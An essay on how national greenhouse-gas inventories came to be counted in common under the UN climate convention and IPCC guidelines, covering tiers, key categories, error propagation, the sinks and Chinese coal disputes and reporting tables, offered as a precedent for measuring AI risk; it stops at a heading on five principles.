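# National greenhouse-gas inventories and their international review as a precedent for measuring AI risk in common

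## How states came to count emissions in the same way

A greenhouse-gas inventory is a country's calculated account of its yearly emissions and removals of greenhouse gases, by source. It covers, for example, carbon dioxide from power stations, methane from cattle and rice fields, nitrous oxide from fertiliser, and the carbon that growing forests take out of the air. Nearly every state has compiled inventories under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (the Convention), the 1992 treaty on which all later global climate agreements rest. Since then, governments have disagreed much less over how to count emissions than over who should cut them and by how much. The United States, for instance, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding cuts, but it continued to submit yearly inventories for more than two decades. How governments came to agree on counting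 emissions is relevant to anyone who hopes they could agree on how much danger from artificial intelligence (AI) to tolerate.

### Calculated, not metered

No country meters every source of its emissions, so inventory compilers work from statistics such as fuel sales, cement output and livestock numbers, many of which governments collect for other reasons. They multiply the amount of an emitting activity (the activity data) by the emissions per unit of that activity (the emission factor). For example, if a country burned 10 million tonnes of coal last year, and each tonne gave off about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide as its carbon combined with oxygen from the air, the country records 24 million tonnes in its inventory.

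The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments commission assessments of climate science, publishes the guidelines for these calculations. The IPCC's *Introduction to the Reference Manual*, from the 1996 edition, uses that one multiplication as the frame for every calculation in the book, but says that most real ones take several more steps. Countries can choose between simpler and more demanding methods, which the IPCC calls tiers. They must still add up their detailed estimates to a common minimum level of detail, so that a rich country's elaborate model can be compared with a poor country's rough multiplication.

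The accuracy of an emissions estimate depends heavily on the source of the gas. Soon after governments signed the Convention, Susan Subak's *Assessing emissions* put the error for a single country's carbon dioxide from energy use at about 6 to 10 percent. For methane from rice fields, it reported a global range of 25 to 170 million tonnes a year. The amount a paddy releases varies with soil, fertiliser, climate and irrigation, and nobody had yet worked out their net effect.

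### The quarrel over sinks

In 1990, the data on emissions were uncertain, and the method of counting them was also disputed. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, used newly assembled data to rank countries by their greenhouse-gas emissions in *World Resources 1990-91*. It concluded that developing countries as a group caused nearly half of the global warming problem. The finding caused a stir because most people had attributed warming to rich countries' use of fossil fuels. According to *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, an article in Down To Earth, a magazine with ties to the Centre for Science and Environment in India, the Centre's Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain responded with a pamphlet, *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They objected to how the institute had shared out the natural sinks among countries.

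A sink is anything that takes greenhouse gas out of the air, chiefly the oceans and growing vegetation. By the IPCC's figures of the time, human activity released about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and a little under half of it stayed in the atmosphere. An estimate of how much a country adds to warming therefore depends on how much of the absorption is credited to it. The institute credited each country in proportion to its emissions. Agarwal and Narain objected that this gave the biggest polluter the biggest share of a common inheritance, and instead credited each country in proportion to its population.

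Suppose two countries together emit 100 units, of which the sinks absorb 50. North has 20 percent of the people and emits 60 units, while South has 80 percent of the people and emits 40. Under the institute's rule, North gets 30 units of credit and South gets 20. Their net emissions are then 30 and 20, so South is responsible for 40 percent of the net total. Under the Centre's rule, North gets 10 units of credit and South gets 40, so North's net emissions are 50 and South's are zero. Both calculations use the same emissions data and the same physics. Applying the Centre's rule to real figures, Agarwal and Narain found that India, China and many other countries of the South no longer contributed to global warming.

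Under the institute's rule the sinks in effect cancel out, since every country's figure shrinks by the same fraction. So the rule cannot by itself explain the "nearly half". That came mostly from what the institute chose to count, and Subak's comparison of five ways of counting shows how much hangs on that choice. Her figures are percentages of the world total, in carbon dioxide equivalent (each gas converted to the amount of carbon dioxide judged to have the same warming effect):

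| What one counts | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy, all years 1860–1986 | 86 | 14 |
| The same, plus land clearance | 68–80 | 20–32 |
| Carbon dioxide from energy, 1988 only | 72 | 28 |
| 1988, adding deforestation and methane from landfills and energy production | 57 | 43 |
| 1988, all sources and gases she considered | 52–57 | 43–48 |

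Neither side won the argument over sinks. One commentator excerpted in Down To Earth thought it fair that rich countries should bear the real burden of emission control, but called the division of sinks by population the basic flaw in the Centre's case. After criticism from many experts, *Should we drop or replace the WRI global index?* set out the remaining options, which were to drop the index or to keep it and replace the institute's calculations with the Centre's.

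*Carbon sinks and responsibility indices* also proposes leaving natural sinks, and changes in the living landscape generally, out of any index of responsibility. Scientists could not say where about 1.6 billion tonnes of the carbon emitted each year went. If it was going into northern forests, as many suspected, rich countries could claim a deduction for their woods while tropical countries were held responsible for clearing theirs, even though the northern forests were only growing back after much older clearances. The essay cites an estimate that half of all human deforestation had happened by 1850. No one could define the natural state from which to measure changes.

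The two groups disagreed mainly about fairness, and each had built its view of fairness into its calculations, so I doubt that a common method would have settled the dispute. Later inventories made agreement easier by leaving the question of fairness to be dealt with elsewhere. Each country reports the emissions and removals that people cause on its territory, and no country's inventory has an entry for the ocean. Managed forests do count, and the land sector has remained contentious. But a government can accept the figure for India's coal emissions without accepting any view of what India owes.

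### From an experts' meeting to common rules

Work on an international method began while that dispute was still going on. In February 1991 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, brought experts together in Paris to write down methods for estimating sources and sinks. A workshop in Bracknell, England, in October 1992 considered preliminary national inventories. Another in Amersfoort, the Netherlands, in February 1993 dealt with methane and nitrous oxide, the gases that were hardest to estimate.

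In June 1992, governments signed the Convention in Rio de Janeiro. Article 4 requires every party, rich or poor, to compile and publish a national inventory using "comparable methodologies". Article 12 requires each, as far as its capacities permit, to send its inventory to the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of all member countries. The treaty does not contain a method, but governments undertook to agree on one later.

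Annex I of the Convention lists the developed countries and those of the former Eastern bloc. *Doomed to fail?* (Herman, 2024) counts 43 members, including the European Union. These members accepted stricter reporting requirements and a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Countries outside the list, including China and India, had lighter duties, and for decades the two groups reported under separate systems.

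The first full IPCC Guidelines came out in 1995. According to the IPCC workbook, specialists in each field of emissions supplied the content. An IPCC support unit compiled the volumes with the secretariats of the OECD and the International Energy Agency. A revised edition followed in 1996. At Kyoto in December 1997, the Annex I countries accepted binding targets that together would cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The conference named the revised 1996 Guidelines as the method for measuring emissions against those targets.

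The IPCC kept working on the method after Kyoto, and in 2000 it introduced the standard of "good practice". *2019 Refinement to the 2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Calvo Buendia, Guendehou and colleagues, 2019) still treats this standard as central. An uncertain estimate can meet it if the compilers have removed any bias, upward or downward, that they could have found and have made the estimate as precise as they practicably can. This is a sensible test for a system that includes both Germany and Chad, because it judges compilers by what they could have known.

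New Guidelines appeared in 2006, but Annex I countries did not have to use them until 2015. In December of that year, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target. The reporting rules they agreed in Katowice, Poland, in 2018 apply the 2006 Guidelines to all countries, with some latitude for developing countries that need it. Counting thus became more uniform even as targets became less so, though some differences in counting remain. Herman, using data from the Convention secretariat, reports that 82 percent of parties used the 2006 Guidelines and 7 percent still used those of 1996. Countries also differed over which edition of the conversion factors for carbon dioxide equivalent they applied.

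### Who writes the method, and who makes it binding

The IPCC's Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories writes the methods, and the conference of the parties decides which of them countries must use. Calvo Buendia and colleagues say that their guidance is relevant to reporting under treaties but does not prescribe it, and that their tables do not replace the formats that the parties agree on. They also recommend no particular metric for converting amounts of one gas into equivalent amounts of another.

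The 2019 Refinement is an example of this procedure. In August 2014 the task force's bureau met in Ottawa and judged the 2006 text sound enough not to need fundamental revision, although parts were out of date. A questionnaire and four expert meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. The full panel approved the project in Nairobi in April 2016 and its outline in Bangkok that October, and the draft was due to go to a plenary session in May 2019. Gillenwater (2020) reports in *Should I use the new IPCC GHG Inventory Guidelines?* that 280 experts from 47 countries, himself included, took part.

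He was unhappy with the form of the result. Replacing the 2006 Guidelines outright was politically unacceptable, he writes, so the new text is a very long amendment, and compilers have to switch between the two documents. Countries were free to use it at once, but the parties still had to decide its formal place in reporting under the Paris Agreement, and in 2020 he could not say when they would. Replying to a reader, his institute said one reason for the slowness was that governments do not want the numbers behind their negotiations to change constantly.

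This line separates the question of whether a method is sound from the question of whether a country has to follow it. The same governments sit in the IPCC, which is an intergovernmental panel, and in the conference, and a government can accept a method as sound without yet committing itself to follow it. The line also keeps certain decisions away from the experts. According to a United Nations record, the committee that prepared the Convention's first conference invited the IPCC to continue its work on inventory methods, but decided for itself that countries should list fuel for international flights and shipping separately, by where it was sold, and as far as possible keep it out of national totals. Deciding which country should count the emissions of a Greek ship that carries Chinese goods to Rotterdam is a question of assignment, like the sharing of sinks, and better chemistry would not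 answer it.

### Did measurement come before targets?

The dates only partly support the simple account in which states first learned to measure emissions and then bargained over targets using figures they trusted.

The Guidelines of 1995 and 1996 preceded the binding targets agreed at Kyoto in 1997. Subak had expected something like this. She thought states were more likely to agree on gases and sources they could measure with confidence, and expected them to resist specific targets for sources without accurate national baselines. The treatment of forests at Kyoto partly supports her view. At first the parties let only certain changes in land use since 1990 count towards the targets, and they did not settle the rest of the land rules until 2001.

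But looser targets already existed. Subak counted roughly two dozen countries that had pledged to stabilise or control their emissions by the time she wrote, most of them considering only carbon dioxide from energy. Whether to include targets and timetables was the most contentious issue in negotiating the Convention, and the aim of returning to 1990 levels was in the text before there was an agreed method for calculating those levels. Governments also set targets without good data on every gas. The Kyoto targets covered six gases, including methane and nitrous oxide, and Subak's table gives error ranges from 20 to 100 percent for the main sources of those two.

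I think part of the explanation is that the targets were percentages of a country's own past emissions. Suppose a country's method overstates its methane by a fifth every year. It reports 120 units for 1990 when the truth is 100, and 108 units for 2010 when the truth is 90, but the cut is 10 percent either way. As long as a country used the same method for both years, a constant percentage error didn't affect the measured cut, so imperfect figures were good enough to bargain over. An error that changes over time does distort the measured cut, and even a constant one can distort a comparison between two countries' absolute levels.

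So shared methods were built partly before the binding targets and partly alongside them, largely in anticipation of those targets. Governments needed an agreed method more urgently than an exact one.

### The AI problem

Some governments and many researchers worry that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale, through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of a system. An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined large-scale harm involving AI will occur within a stated period, such as a 1 percent chance that within the next ten years an event involving AI kills more than a million people. People make these estimates largely by judgement, helped by whatever tests and statistics they have.

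If states wanted to agree on a tolerable level of this risk, they would need estimates that mean the same thing. Suppose one government announces a risk of 1 percent, meaning over a decade, and another announces 0.1 percent, meaning over a single year. If the yearly risk is constant, the two estimates are about equal. But if the first government also counts attacks by terrorists who use AI, while the second counts only accidents, the estimates cannot be compared until someone separates the two kinds of risk. A shared ceiling of, say, one in ten thousand a year would have the same problem, because each government could declare itself under the ceiling by its own definition. Similarly, two research groups working from similar emissions data could make India a large contributor to warming or no contributor at all.

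States have not agreed on which AI harm to measure, over what period, or how to estimate the risk. They also start from a worse position than the experts who met in Paris in 1991. Those experts were estimating emissions that had already occurred, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. Most countries had also been keeping statistics for decades on fuel burning, the largest source of those emissions.

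## How a country's total is calculated

Compilers of most inventories start from fuel statistics and follow rules to reach one national total. *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) describes the structure. Compilers sort emissions into five sectors: energy; industrial processes and product use; agriculture, forestry and other land use; waste; and a small remainder. Each sector contains categories such as transport, which contain sub-categories such as cars. Compilers estimate each gas at the lowest level and add the estimates up to the national total. To add methane to carbon dioxide, they first convert it to carbon dioxide equivalent, using factors that themselves depend on a forecast.

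Several rules exist only to ensure that each tonne is counted once. A lorry driver who fills up in Luxembourg and burns the diesel in Germany adds to Luxembourg's total, because governments have much better figures for fuel sales than for where the fuel went. Compilers count carbon dioxide from burning wood in the land sector, as carbon lost from the forest, and list it under energy only for information. They attribute all emissions and removals on managed land to people. Natural causes also make these vary from year to year, sometimes a lot, and compilers assume that the variations average out.

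### The three tiers

For each sub-category the compiler does the same multiplication:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

The tiers differ mainly in where the emission factor comes from. Tier 1 uses a default factor from the IPCC Guidelines. Tier 2 uses a factor based on measurements in the country. Tier 3 replaces the single factor with a detailed model or measurements at the source.

Suppose a country's power stations burned coal with an energy content of 10,000 terajoules (TJ). One terajoule is roughly the heat in 39 tonnes of ordinary hard coal. The IPCC default for such coal is 25.8 tonnes of carbon per TJ, and the 1996 Guidelines assume that 98 percent of the carbon burns. Each tonne of carbon that burns makes 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because it combines with oxygen. So the Tier 1 estimate is

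10,000 × 25.8 × 0.98 × 44/12 ≈ 927,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

(The 2006 edition assumes that all the carbon burns, which gives 946,000 tonnes.) For its 2005 inventory, China used national figures of 26.1 tonnes of carbon per TJ for ordinary hard coal, with 93 percent of the carbon burning (reproduced in Teng and Zhu, 2015, *Which estimation is more accurate?*). With those figures, the same 10,000 TJ gives 890,000 tonnes, 4 percent less.

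For Tier 3, the compiler would calculate emissions plant by plant. In an invented example, a modern plant burned 6,000 TJ of coal with 26.4 tonnes of carbon per TJ and left 3 percent of the carbon in the ash, while an old plant burned 4,000 TJ with 25.7 tonnes per TJ and left 12 percent. Together they emitted 895,000 tonnes of CO2.

Livestock emissions take more steps to calculate. *Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) works out the methane from the manure of 350,000 dairy cows by a Tier 1 method. Each cow weighs 570 kilograms and produces 7.5 kilograms of volatile solids (the part of dung that can rot) a day for each tonne of body weight, which comes to about 1,560 kilograms a year per cow. Farmers keep a quarter of this as slurry, which rots without air and gives off 33.8 grams of methane per kilogram of volatile solids. They stack 47 percent as solid manure, which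 gives off 3.2 grams per kilogram, and the cows drop the other 28 percent on pasture, where it gives off 0.6 grams. The herd's manure emits 5,530 tonnes of methane a year, 4,610 of them from slurry.

The higher tiers would give different estimates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that national feeding records show 8.4 kilograms of volatile solids instead of 7.5, and that measurements in the country's rather cold slurry stores show 25 grams of methane instead of 33.8. The Tier 2 estimate is then 4,850 tonnes. A Tier 3 model might account for how the temperature of the stores changes through the year. If it gave 40 grams for slurry from the summer half and 8 for slurry from the winter half, the estimate would be 4,690 tonnes.

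| Method | 10,000 TJ of coal, tonnes of carbon dioxide | Manure of 350,000 dairy cows, tonnes of methane |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 927,000 | 5,530 |
| Tier 2 | 890,000 | 4,850 |
| Tier 3 | 895,000 | 4,690 |

The coal estimate barely changes, because the carbon in a terajoule of coal varies little from place to place. The manure estimate falls by 15 percent, though it could as easily have risen.

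Paciornik and colleagues report that the United States has estimated the change in carbon stored in its cropland soils by all three tiers. At Tier 1, with default factors, the 95 percent confidence interval was plus or minus 59 percent of the estimate. At Tier 2, the compilers derived national factors from field experiments, including 46 on tillage and 35 on the conversion of land to crops, and the interval narrowed to 40 percent. At Tier 3, they used a computer model of water, crop growth and decay in the soil, checked it against independent measurements and corrected for the bias they found, and the interval narrowed to 16 percent. Several of the main datasets, such as land use and cropping histories, were the same at every tier, so most of the gain in precision came from better knowledge of how soils respond.

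Moving to a higher tier can widen the stated uncertainty range, as IPCC (2006) warns in its original chapter on uncertainty. This usually happens because the simpler method left something out, which made its range too narrow. Readers who compare countries therefore need to keep in mind that a government reporting a wider range after a costly improvement may know more than it did before.

### Which sources get the better method

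Few governments can afford national measurements for every source. Compilers therefore identify key categories, the sources and sinks that matter most to the total, its trend or its uncertainty. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and Gillenwater, 2019) describes a basic procedure for this that needs only a spreadsheet.

The compiler first measures each category by its size:

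level share = size of the category ÷ sum of the sizes of all categories

To identify the key categories, the compiler counts removals as positive numbers, so that a big forest sink ranks alongside a big source. The compiler then sorts the categories from largest to smallest and selects them in that order until their shares add up to 95 percent.

A small source that is growing fast would escape this test, so there is another for the trend:

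trend value = change in the category since the base year ÷ change in the national total

The compiler ignores minus signs and divides each value by the sum of all the values. This cancels out the change in the national total, leaving each category's change as a share of all the changes. The compiler then sorts these shares and again adds them, largest first, until they reach 95 percent. A category that is key by either test, in the base year or the latest year, stays on the list.

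In this invented country, emissions are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Category | Base year | Latest year | Running share of latest total, % | Share of all changes, % | Key category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power, carbon dioxide | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Yes, by size and change |
| Road transport, carbon dioxide | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | Yes, by size and change |
| Cattle digestion, methane | 12 | 12 | 82 | 0 | Yes, by size |
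| Landfills, methane | 6 | 8 | 90 | 8 | Yes, by size and change |
| Cement, carbon dioxide | 5 | 5 | 95 | 0 | Yes, by size |
| Refrigerants, fluorinated gases | 0 | 3 | 98 | 12 | Yes, by change |
| Manure, methane | 2 | 2 | 100 | 0 | No |

This country should collect national data on cattle feed, landfill waste and refrigerants, even though refrigerants make up only 3 percent of its emissions. It can keep using the default method for manure, because the model of slurry stores described above would be wasted effort.

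Under the reporting rules agreed in Katowice, a developing country that needs flexibility may stop adding categories at a lower share of the total, but no lower than 85 percent. In the table, landfills would take the running share past 85 percent, so cement would drop off the list. The saving looks small here because the country has only seven categories. Finland's inventory for 2016 has many small categories. Its ten largest make up 71 percent of the total, and the next sixteen add only another 22 percent. The largest, at 32 percent, is the carbon that its standing forests take up. Methane from manure is not among the first 26.

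Which categories count as key depends on how finely the compiler divides them. Splitting cattle into forty regional herds, all calculated with the same emission factor, could make each herd too small to be key. Goodwin and colleagues tell compilers to split categories only where the methods or data differ. They also ask compilers to list emissions and removals from land separately, because two large flows that nearly cancel would otherwise look unimportant. They let compilers use judgement to add a source that is likely to grow, or one that nobody has yet managed to estimate.

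Once a country has listed its key categories, the compiler uses a decision tree to choose a method for each category. If a category isn't key, the compiler can use whatever method suits the available data. If it is key and the data exist, the compiler follows the stricter tree for that source, which in most cases leads to Tier 2 or 3. If the data don't exist, the country should collect them unless doing so would seriously reduce the money and staff available for its other key categories. In that case it may use Tier 1, but it has to explain why in its report and give that category priority for improvement.

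Under this last branch, a poor country can use a default for its largest source without breaking the rules, and it leaves a written record of what it still has to do.

### How the errors combine

Compilers attach a range to each estimate, normally a 95 percent confidence interval, which should contain the true value with 95 percent probability. To get a range for the whole country, they must combine the ranges of hundreds of inputs. Paciornik and colleagues give two ways to do this.

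Error propagation uses two formulas. When a compiler multiplies quantities, the percentage uncertainty U of the product is

U = √(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

If the amount of coal is uncertain by 3 percent and the emission factor by 4 percent, the emissions are uncertain by √(9 + 16) = 5 percent. The result is less than 3 + 4 because the two errors are unlikely to be at their largest in the same direction at once.

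When a compiler adds quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, each with its own percentage uncertainty, the formula is

U = √((U₁x₁)² + (U₂x₂)² + … + (Uₙxₙ)²) ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

In the invented country, the estimate for coal power is uncertain by 5 percent (2.0 million tonnes), road transport by 5 percent (1.5), cattle by 30 percent (3.6), landfills by 50 percent (4.0), cement by 8 percent (0.4), refrigerants by 40 percent (1.2) and manure by 40 percent (0.8). The squares of the tonnages sum to 37.45, and the square root of that is 6.1. The national total is 100 million tonnes, plus or minus 6.1 percent.

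Cattle and landfills make up a fifth of the emissions but contribute 77 percent of the sum of squares. Halving the uncertainty of the landfill estimate would reduce the uncertainty of the national total from 6.1 to 5.0 percent, while halving the uncertainty for coal would reduce it only to 5.9 percent. For this reason, compilers can use a more demanding form of key category analysis that also weights each category by its uncertainty.

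These formulas are valid only if the inputs are independent, their ranges are roughly symmetrical, and their uncertainties are not too large. Paciornik and colleagues give two limits for the uncertainties that do not quite agree. One is an uncertainty of about 30 percent, and the other is a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean, which for a bell-shaped distribution means a range of nearly 60 percent. The formula for products does not work for division. For trends, compilers also have to assume that the percentage uncertainties were the same in the base year as they are now. Many inventories fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and Paciornik and colleagues accept the result as an approximation.

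The alternative is Monte Carlo simulation. The compiler describes each input by a probability distribution, and a computer draws one value at random from each and calculates the emissions. After many thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the answers give the range. According to the GHG Management Institute, which trains inventory compilers, the technique can handle distributions of any physically possible shape, inputs that vary together, and models much more complicated than a multiplication. The compiler has to know more to use it, because it requires specifying every distribution and the links between them.

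Paciornik and colleagues ran both methods on the manure of the 350,000 cows. The inputs were uncertain by 3 percent (number of cows), 4 percent (their weight), 20 percent (volatile solids), 20 percent (share in each storage system) and 30 percent (methane per kilogram). Each storage system is therefore uncertain by

√(3² + 4² + 20² + 20² + 30²) ≈ 41.5 percent

and adding the three systems gives 35.2 percent for the herd. Monte Carlo simulation gave 37.2 percent, or 36.4 when the computer took account of the fact that the three shares must add up to one.

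The simple formulas therefore slightly understated the uncertainty. Most of the gap arises because all three storage systems use the same count of cows, weight and figure for volatile solids. An error in any of these pushes all three results in the same direction, but the formula for sums treats the results as independent. If the compiler takes the shared inputs out, adds up the rest and brings the shared inputs back in at the end, the same two formulas give 36.9 percent. The understatement would be much larger in a country that used one doubtful statistic in dozens of categories.

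### Which numbers are soft

The IPCC's 2022 assessment of ways to limit climate change put these ranges on the world's emissions, as 90 percent intervals:

| Gas and source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry | ±8% |
| Methane | ±30% |
| Fluorinated gases | ±30% |
| Nitrous oxide | ±60% |
| Carbon dioxide from land use and forestry | ±70% |

Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is the easiest to estimate because nearly all the carbon in a fuel ends up in the air, so emissions can be roughly estimated from the amount of carbon burned. Sellers, buyers and tax offices also have reasons to count fuel because it costs money, and Paciornik and colleagues give this as the reason activity data tend to be more certain than emission factors. They warn that such statistics are often precise but wrong. A survey that misses small mines every year, for example, will produce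 a smooth series that is always too low.

Microbes produce most of the nitrous oxide and much of the methane, and their output depends on warmth, water and the supply of air. The default in the 2006 Guidelines is that 1 percent of the nitrogen farmers put on their fields escapes directly from the soil as nitrous oxide, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent. In the land sector, the net figure is often a small difference between two large, uncertain ones. If a forest takes up 100 units of carbon and loses 95, and each figure is uncertain by 10 units, the net removal is 5 units, plus or minus 14, so the compiler can't be sure that the forest is a sink.

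A country whose emissions come mostly from cattle and rice will therefore have a less certain total than one whose emissions come mostly from coal and cars, however good its statisticians are. Paciornik and colleagues caution against treating the total's uncertainty range as a grade for the inventory's quality.

### Why tiers made agreement easier

The IPCC offers countries more than one method. Perhaps thirty countries could have followed a single demanding method, while a single simple one would have kept Germany from using its plant records. In a brochure on the 2006 Guidelines, the IPCC says that a major concern in drafting them was whether countries with limited resources or experience could use them.

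The tiers let a government with poor statistics take part immediately. With an estimate of fuel use, a livestock count and the published default factors, it can produce a first inventory with the same categories, gases and units as everyone else's. It does not need to persuade anyone that the default factors are unbiased, because experts from many countries chose them before anyone knew what its total would be. A government can use a different factor to reflect its national circumstances, but it has to justify the choice and document where the factor came from.

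The tiers make countries' methods comparable, but estimates made with the same method can differ in accuracy. If two countries both use Tier 1, one estimate may be 5 percent from the truth and the other 30 percent. Measuring national factors costs money, and a government has more reason to spend it if it expects a lower estimate as a result. The decision tree counteracts this incentive by calling for better data on large sources, whether the estimate might rise or fall.

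Tiers seem to be the easiest part of the system to adapt for states estimating AI risk together, because countries with no AI laboratories and few specialists would also need a way to take part. But the IPCC's default values summarise measurements of coal and cattle, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to derive such values.

### The dispute over Chinese coal

A default emission factor can be badly wrong for a particular country. In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015) analysed 602 coal samples from China's 100 largest mining areas and data from 4,243 state-owned mines. They concluded that Chinese coal, the largest single source of carbon dioxide in the world, had emission factors 40 percent below the IPCC defaults.

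Per unit of energy there was almost no difference. Weighted by production, the samples contained 26.3 tonnes of carbon per TJ, against the default of 25.8. But China counts its coal in tonnes, and a tonne of Chinese coal holds much less energy because so much of it is ash: 27 percent on average in the samples, against 14 percent in American coal. Multiplying the energy in gigajoules per tonne, the kilograms of carbon per gigajoule and the share that burns gives the carbon released by one tonne of coal:

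default: 28.2 × 25.8 × 0.98 ≈ 713 kilograms

measured: 20.6 × 26.3 × 0.92 ≈ 499 kilograms

A compiler who starts with 10,000 TJ and uses the default would be off by only a few percent. One who starts with a million tonnes and also uses the default energy content would report 713,000 tonnes of carbon instead of 499,000. The measured figure is 30 percent below the default. Liu and colleagues seem to have reached 40 percent by dividing the difference by the measured figure instead of the default.

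They also made their own estimate of China's energy use, about 10 percent above the national statistics, and a much lower one for cement. In total, they estimated China's 2013 emissions at 2.49 billion tonnes of carbon, plus or minus 7.3 percent, compared with 2.84 billion in a widely used international database. They thought earlier estimates for 2000 to 2013 were 2.9 billion tonnes too high, more than China's forests were thought to have absorbed between 1990 and 2007. They also wrote that China's own report to the Convention for 2005 was about 12 percent too high.

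Within weeks Teng and Zhu had written a reply, which a Chinese journal published that year. Zhu worked at an institute of the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministry responsible for the official inventory, so the pair had a stake in the dispute. But several of their objections can be checked with simple arithmetic.

The IPCC publishes separate default values for five types of coal. The 713 kilograms is the value for coking coal, the highest of the five. Calculated in the same way, ordinary hard coal comes to 652 kilograms and lignite, a soft brown coal, to 322. Liu and colleagues had compared an average for all Chinese coal with the default for coking coal. China's inventory did not use these defaults. Its compilers worked from laboratory records of four types of coal, and their average for 2005 was 533 kilograms per tonne, about 7 percent above the measured 499.

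The gap between Liu and colleagues' estimate and China's official total also shrinks when the two cover the same sources. The official figure they used included emissions from lime, steel and other processes, which their own estimate left out. Teng and Zhu removed these and found a gap of 7.6 percent, or 5.6 percent if both estimates are based on the supply of fuel (production plus imports, minus exports and changes in stocks), as Liu and colleagues' was. The 5.6 percent gap is within the uncertainty Liu and colleagues gave for their own result.

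On this evidence, Teng and Zhu were right about the official inventory, but the IPCC's default values were still too high for Chinese coal. By Teng and Zhu's figures, Chinese coal in 2011 was 78 percent bituminous (hard coal), 13 percent anthracite and 9 percent lignite. Applying the IPCC's value for each type to that mix, and treating all the bituminous coal as the ordinary kind, gives an average of about 630 kilograms of carbon per tonne. The measurements by Liu and colleagues are about a fifth below that, and the official figure for 2005 is also well below the default for that year's mix. The two sides measured different coal, one sampling it as it left the mine and the other using records of coal as sold, usually after sorting and washing. Still, if China had stayed at Tier 1 and counted coal by the tonne, it would have overstated its largest source of emissions by roughly a fifth.

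The dispute did not produce an agreed number, but it pushed both sides to recommend learning more about the coal. Dabo Guan, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told SINC, a Spanish science news agency, that India and Indonesia also needed to know the physical properties of the coal they burned. Berlage reported in *China's emissions 14% lower than IPCC thought* that the climate scientist Pep Canadell thought the revision made China's climate targets neither easier nor harder to meet, because the speed and trend of energy use mattered most.

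That holds only if the factor stays constant, and Teng and Zhu pointed out that it had not. Between 2005 and 2011, anthracite's share of Chinese coal production fell from 23 to 13 percent, while lignite's share doubled. Liu and colleagues had applied one average, based on the 2011 mix, to every year. A factor that was right for 2011 would understate emissions in 2005, when the coal contained more carbon, and so exaggerate the growth between those years. Teng and Zhu could not say by how much, because nobody had a complete data series on the quality of coal as mined. They urged the government to record coal as sold instead, because that was what laboratories had been testing.

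## Reporting tables and the rules for gaps, revisions and secrets

The dispute over Chinese coal was about how much energy a tonne holds, how much carbon it contains per unit of energy, and how much of that carbon burns. A reader who sees only a national total can't check any of these. Under the Paris Agreement, each country therefore submits a set of tables, with the same rows and columns for every country, and a document in which the compilers explain their methods, data and uncertainties. In rich countries this document is often several hundred pages long.

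UNFCCC (2023), a training course for reviewers by the Convention's secretariat, divides the tables into three levels. Background tables hold the activity data and emission factors for a group of sources, sectoral tables hold the emissions of a whole sector, and summary tables hold the national totals. A few more tables cover matters that affect every sector, such as gaps and revisions. According to UNFCCC's *Biennial Transparency Reports*, only people nominated by their government can open the shared online tool, which generates the tables from the figures they enter.

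### One table, row by row

Cattle, sheep and some other animals give off methane as they digest their feed, and one of the background tables covers only this. It has a row for each kind of animal. With invented figures, and without a few minor rows such as camels and deer, it looks like this:

| Animal | Number (thousands) | Feed energy per head (megajoules a day) | Share turned into methane (%) | Methane per head (kilograms a year) | Methane (thousand tonnes) |
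|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cattle | 350 | 300 | 6.5 | 127.9 | 44.8 |
| Other cattle | 600 | 140 | 6.5 | 59.7 | 35.8 |
| Sheep | 1,000 | NE | NE | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Pigs | 2,000 | NE | NE | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Buffalo | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Goats | 20 | NE | NE | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Horses | 30 | NE | NE | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| Mules and asses | IE | IE | IE | IE | IE |
| Poultry | 12,000 | NE | NE | NE | NE |
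| Total | | | | | 92.2 |

A dairy cow eats feed containing 300 megajoules a day, and 6.5 percent of that, 19.5 megajoules, leaves her as methane. That is about 7,120 megajoules a year. A kilogram of methane holds 55.65 megajoules, so she emits 128 kilograms a year, and the herd of 350,000 emits 44,800 tonnes. The row for other cattle is calculated the same way.

The compiler used Tier 1 defaults for sheep, pigs, goats and horses and did not estimate what they eat, so the two feed columns contain NE, for "not estimated". The buffalo row contains NO, for "not occurring", because the country has none. The mule row contains IE, for "included elsewhere", because the livestock census counts mules with horses. Poultry are the only animals the country has but reports no emissions for, because the IPCC found too little data to offer a method.

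The column for methane per head holds the implied emission factor, which is emissions divided by activity data. A country that runs a Tier 3 model of its herds has no single factor to report, but it must still fill in this column. A reviewer can then compare its figure with that of a country that used a default factor, and ask about it if, for example, its cows seem to emit half as much methane as those in neighbouring countries. The total of 92.2 thousand tonnes goes into the table for agriculture. The national summary lists it as 2.58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, because the Paris rules count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

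### Five principles

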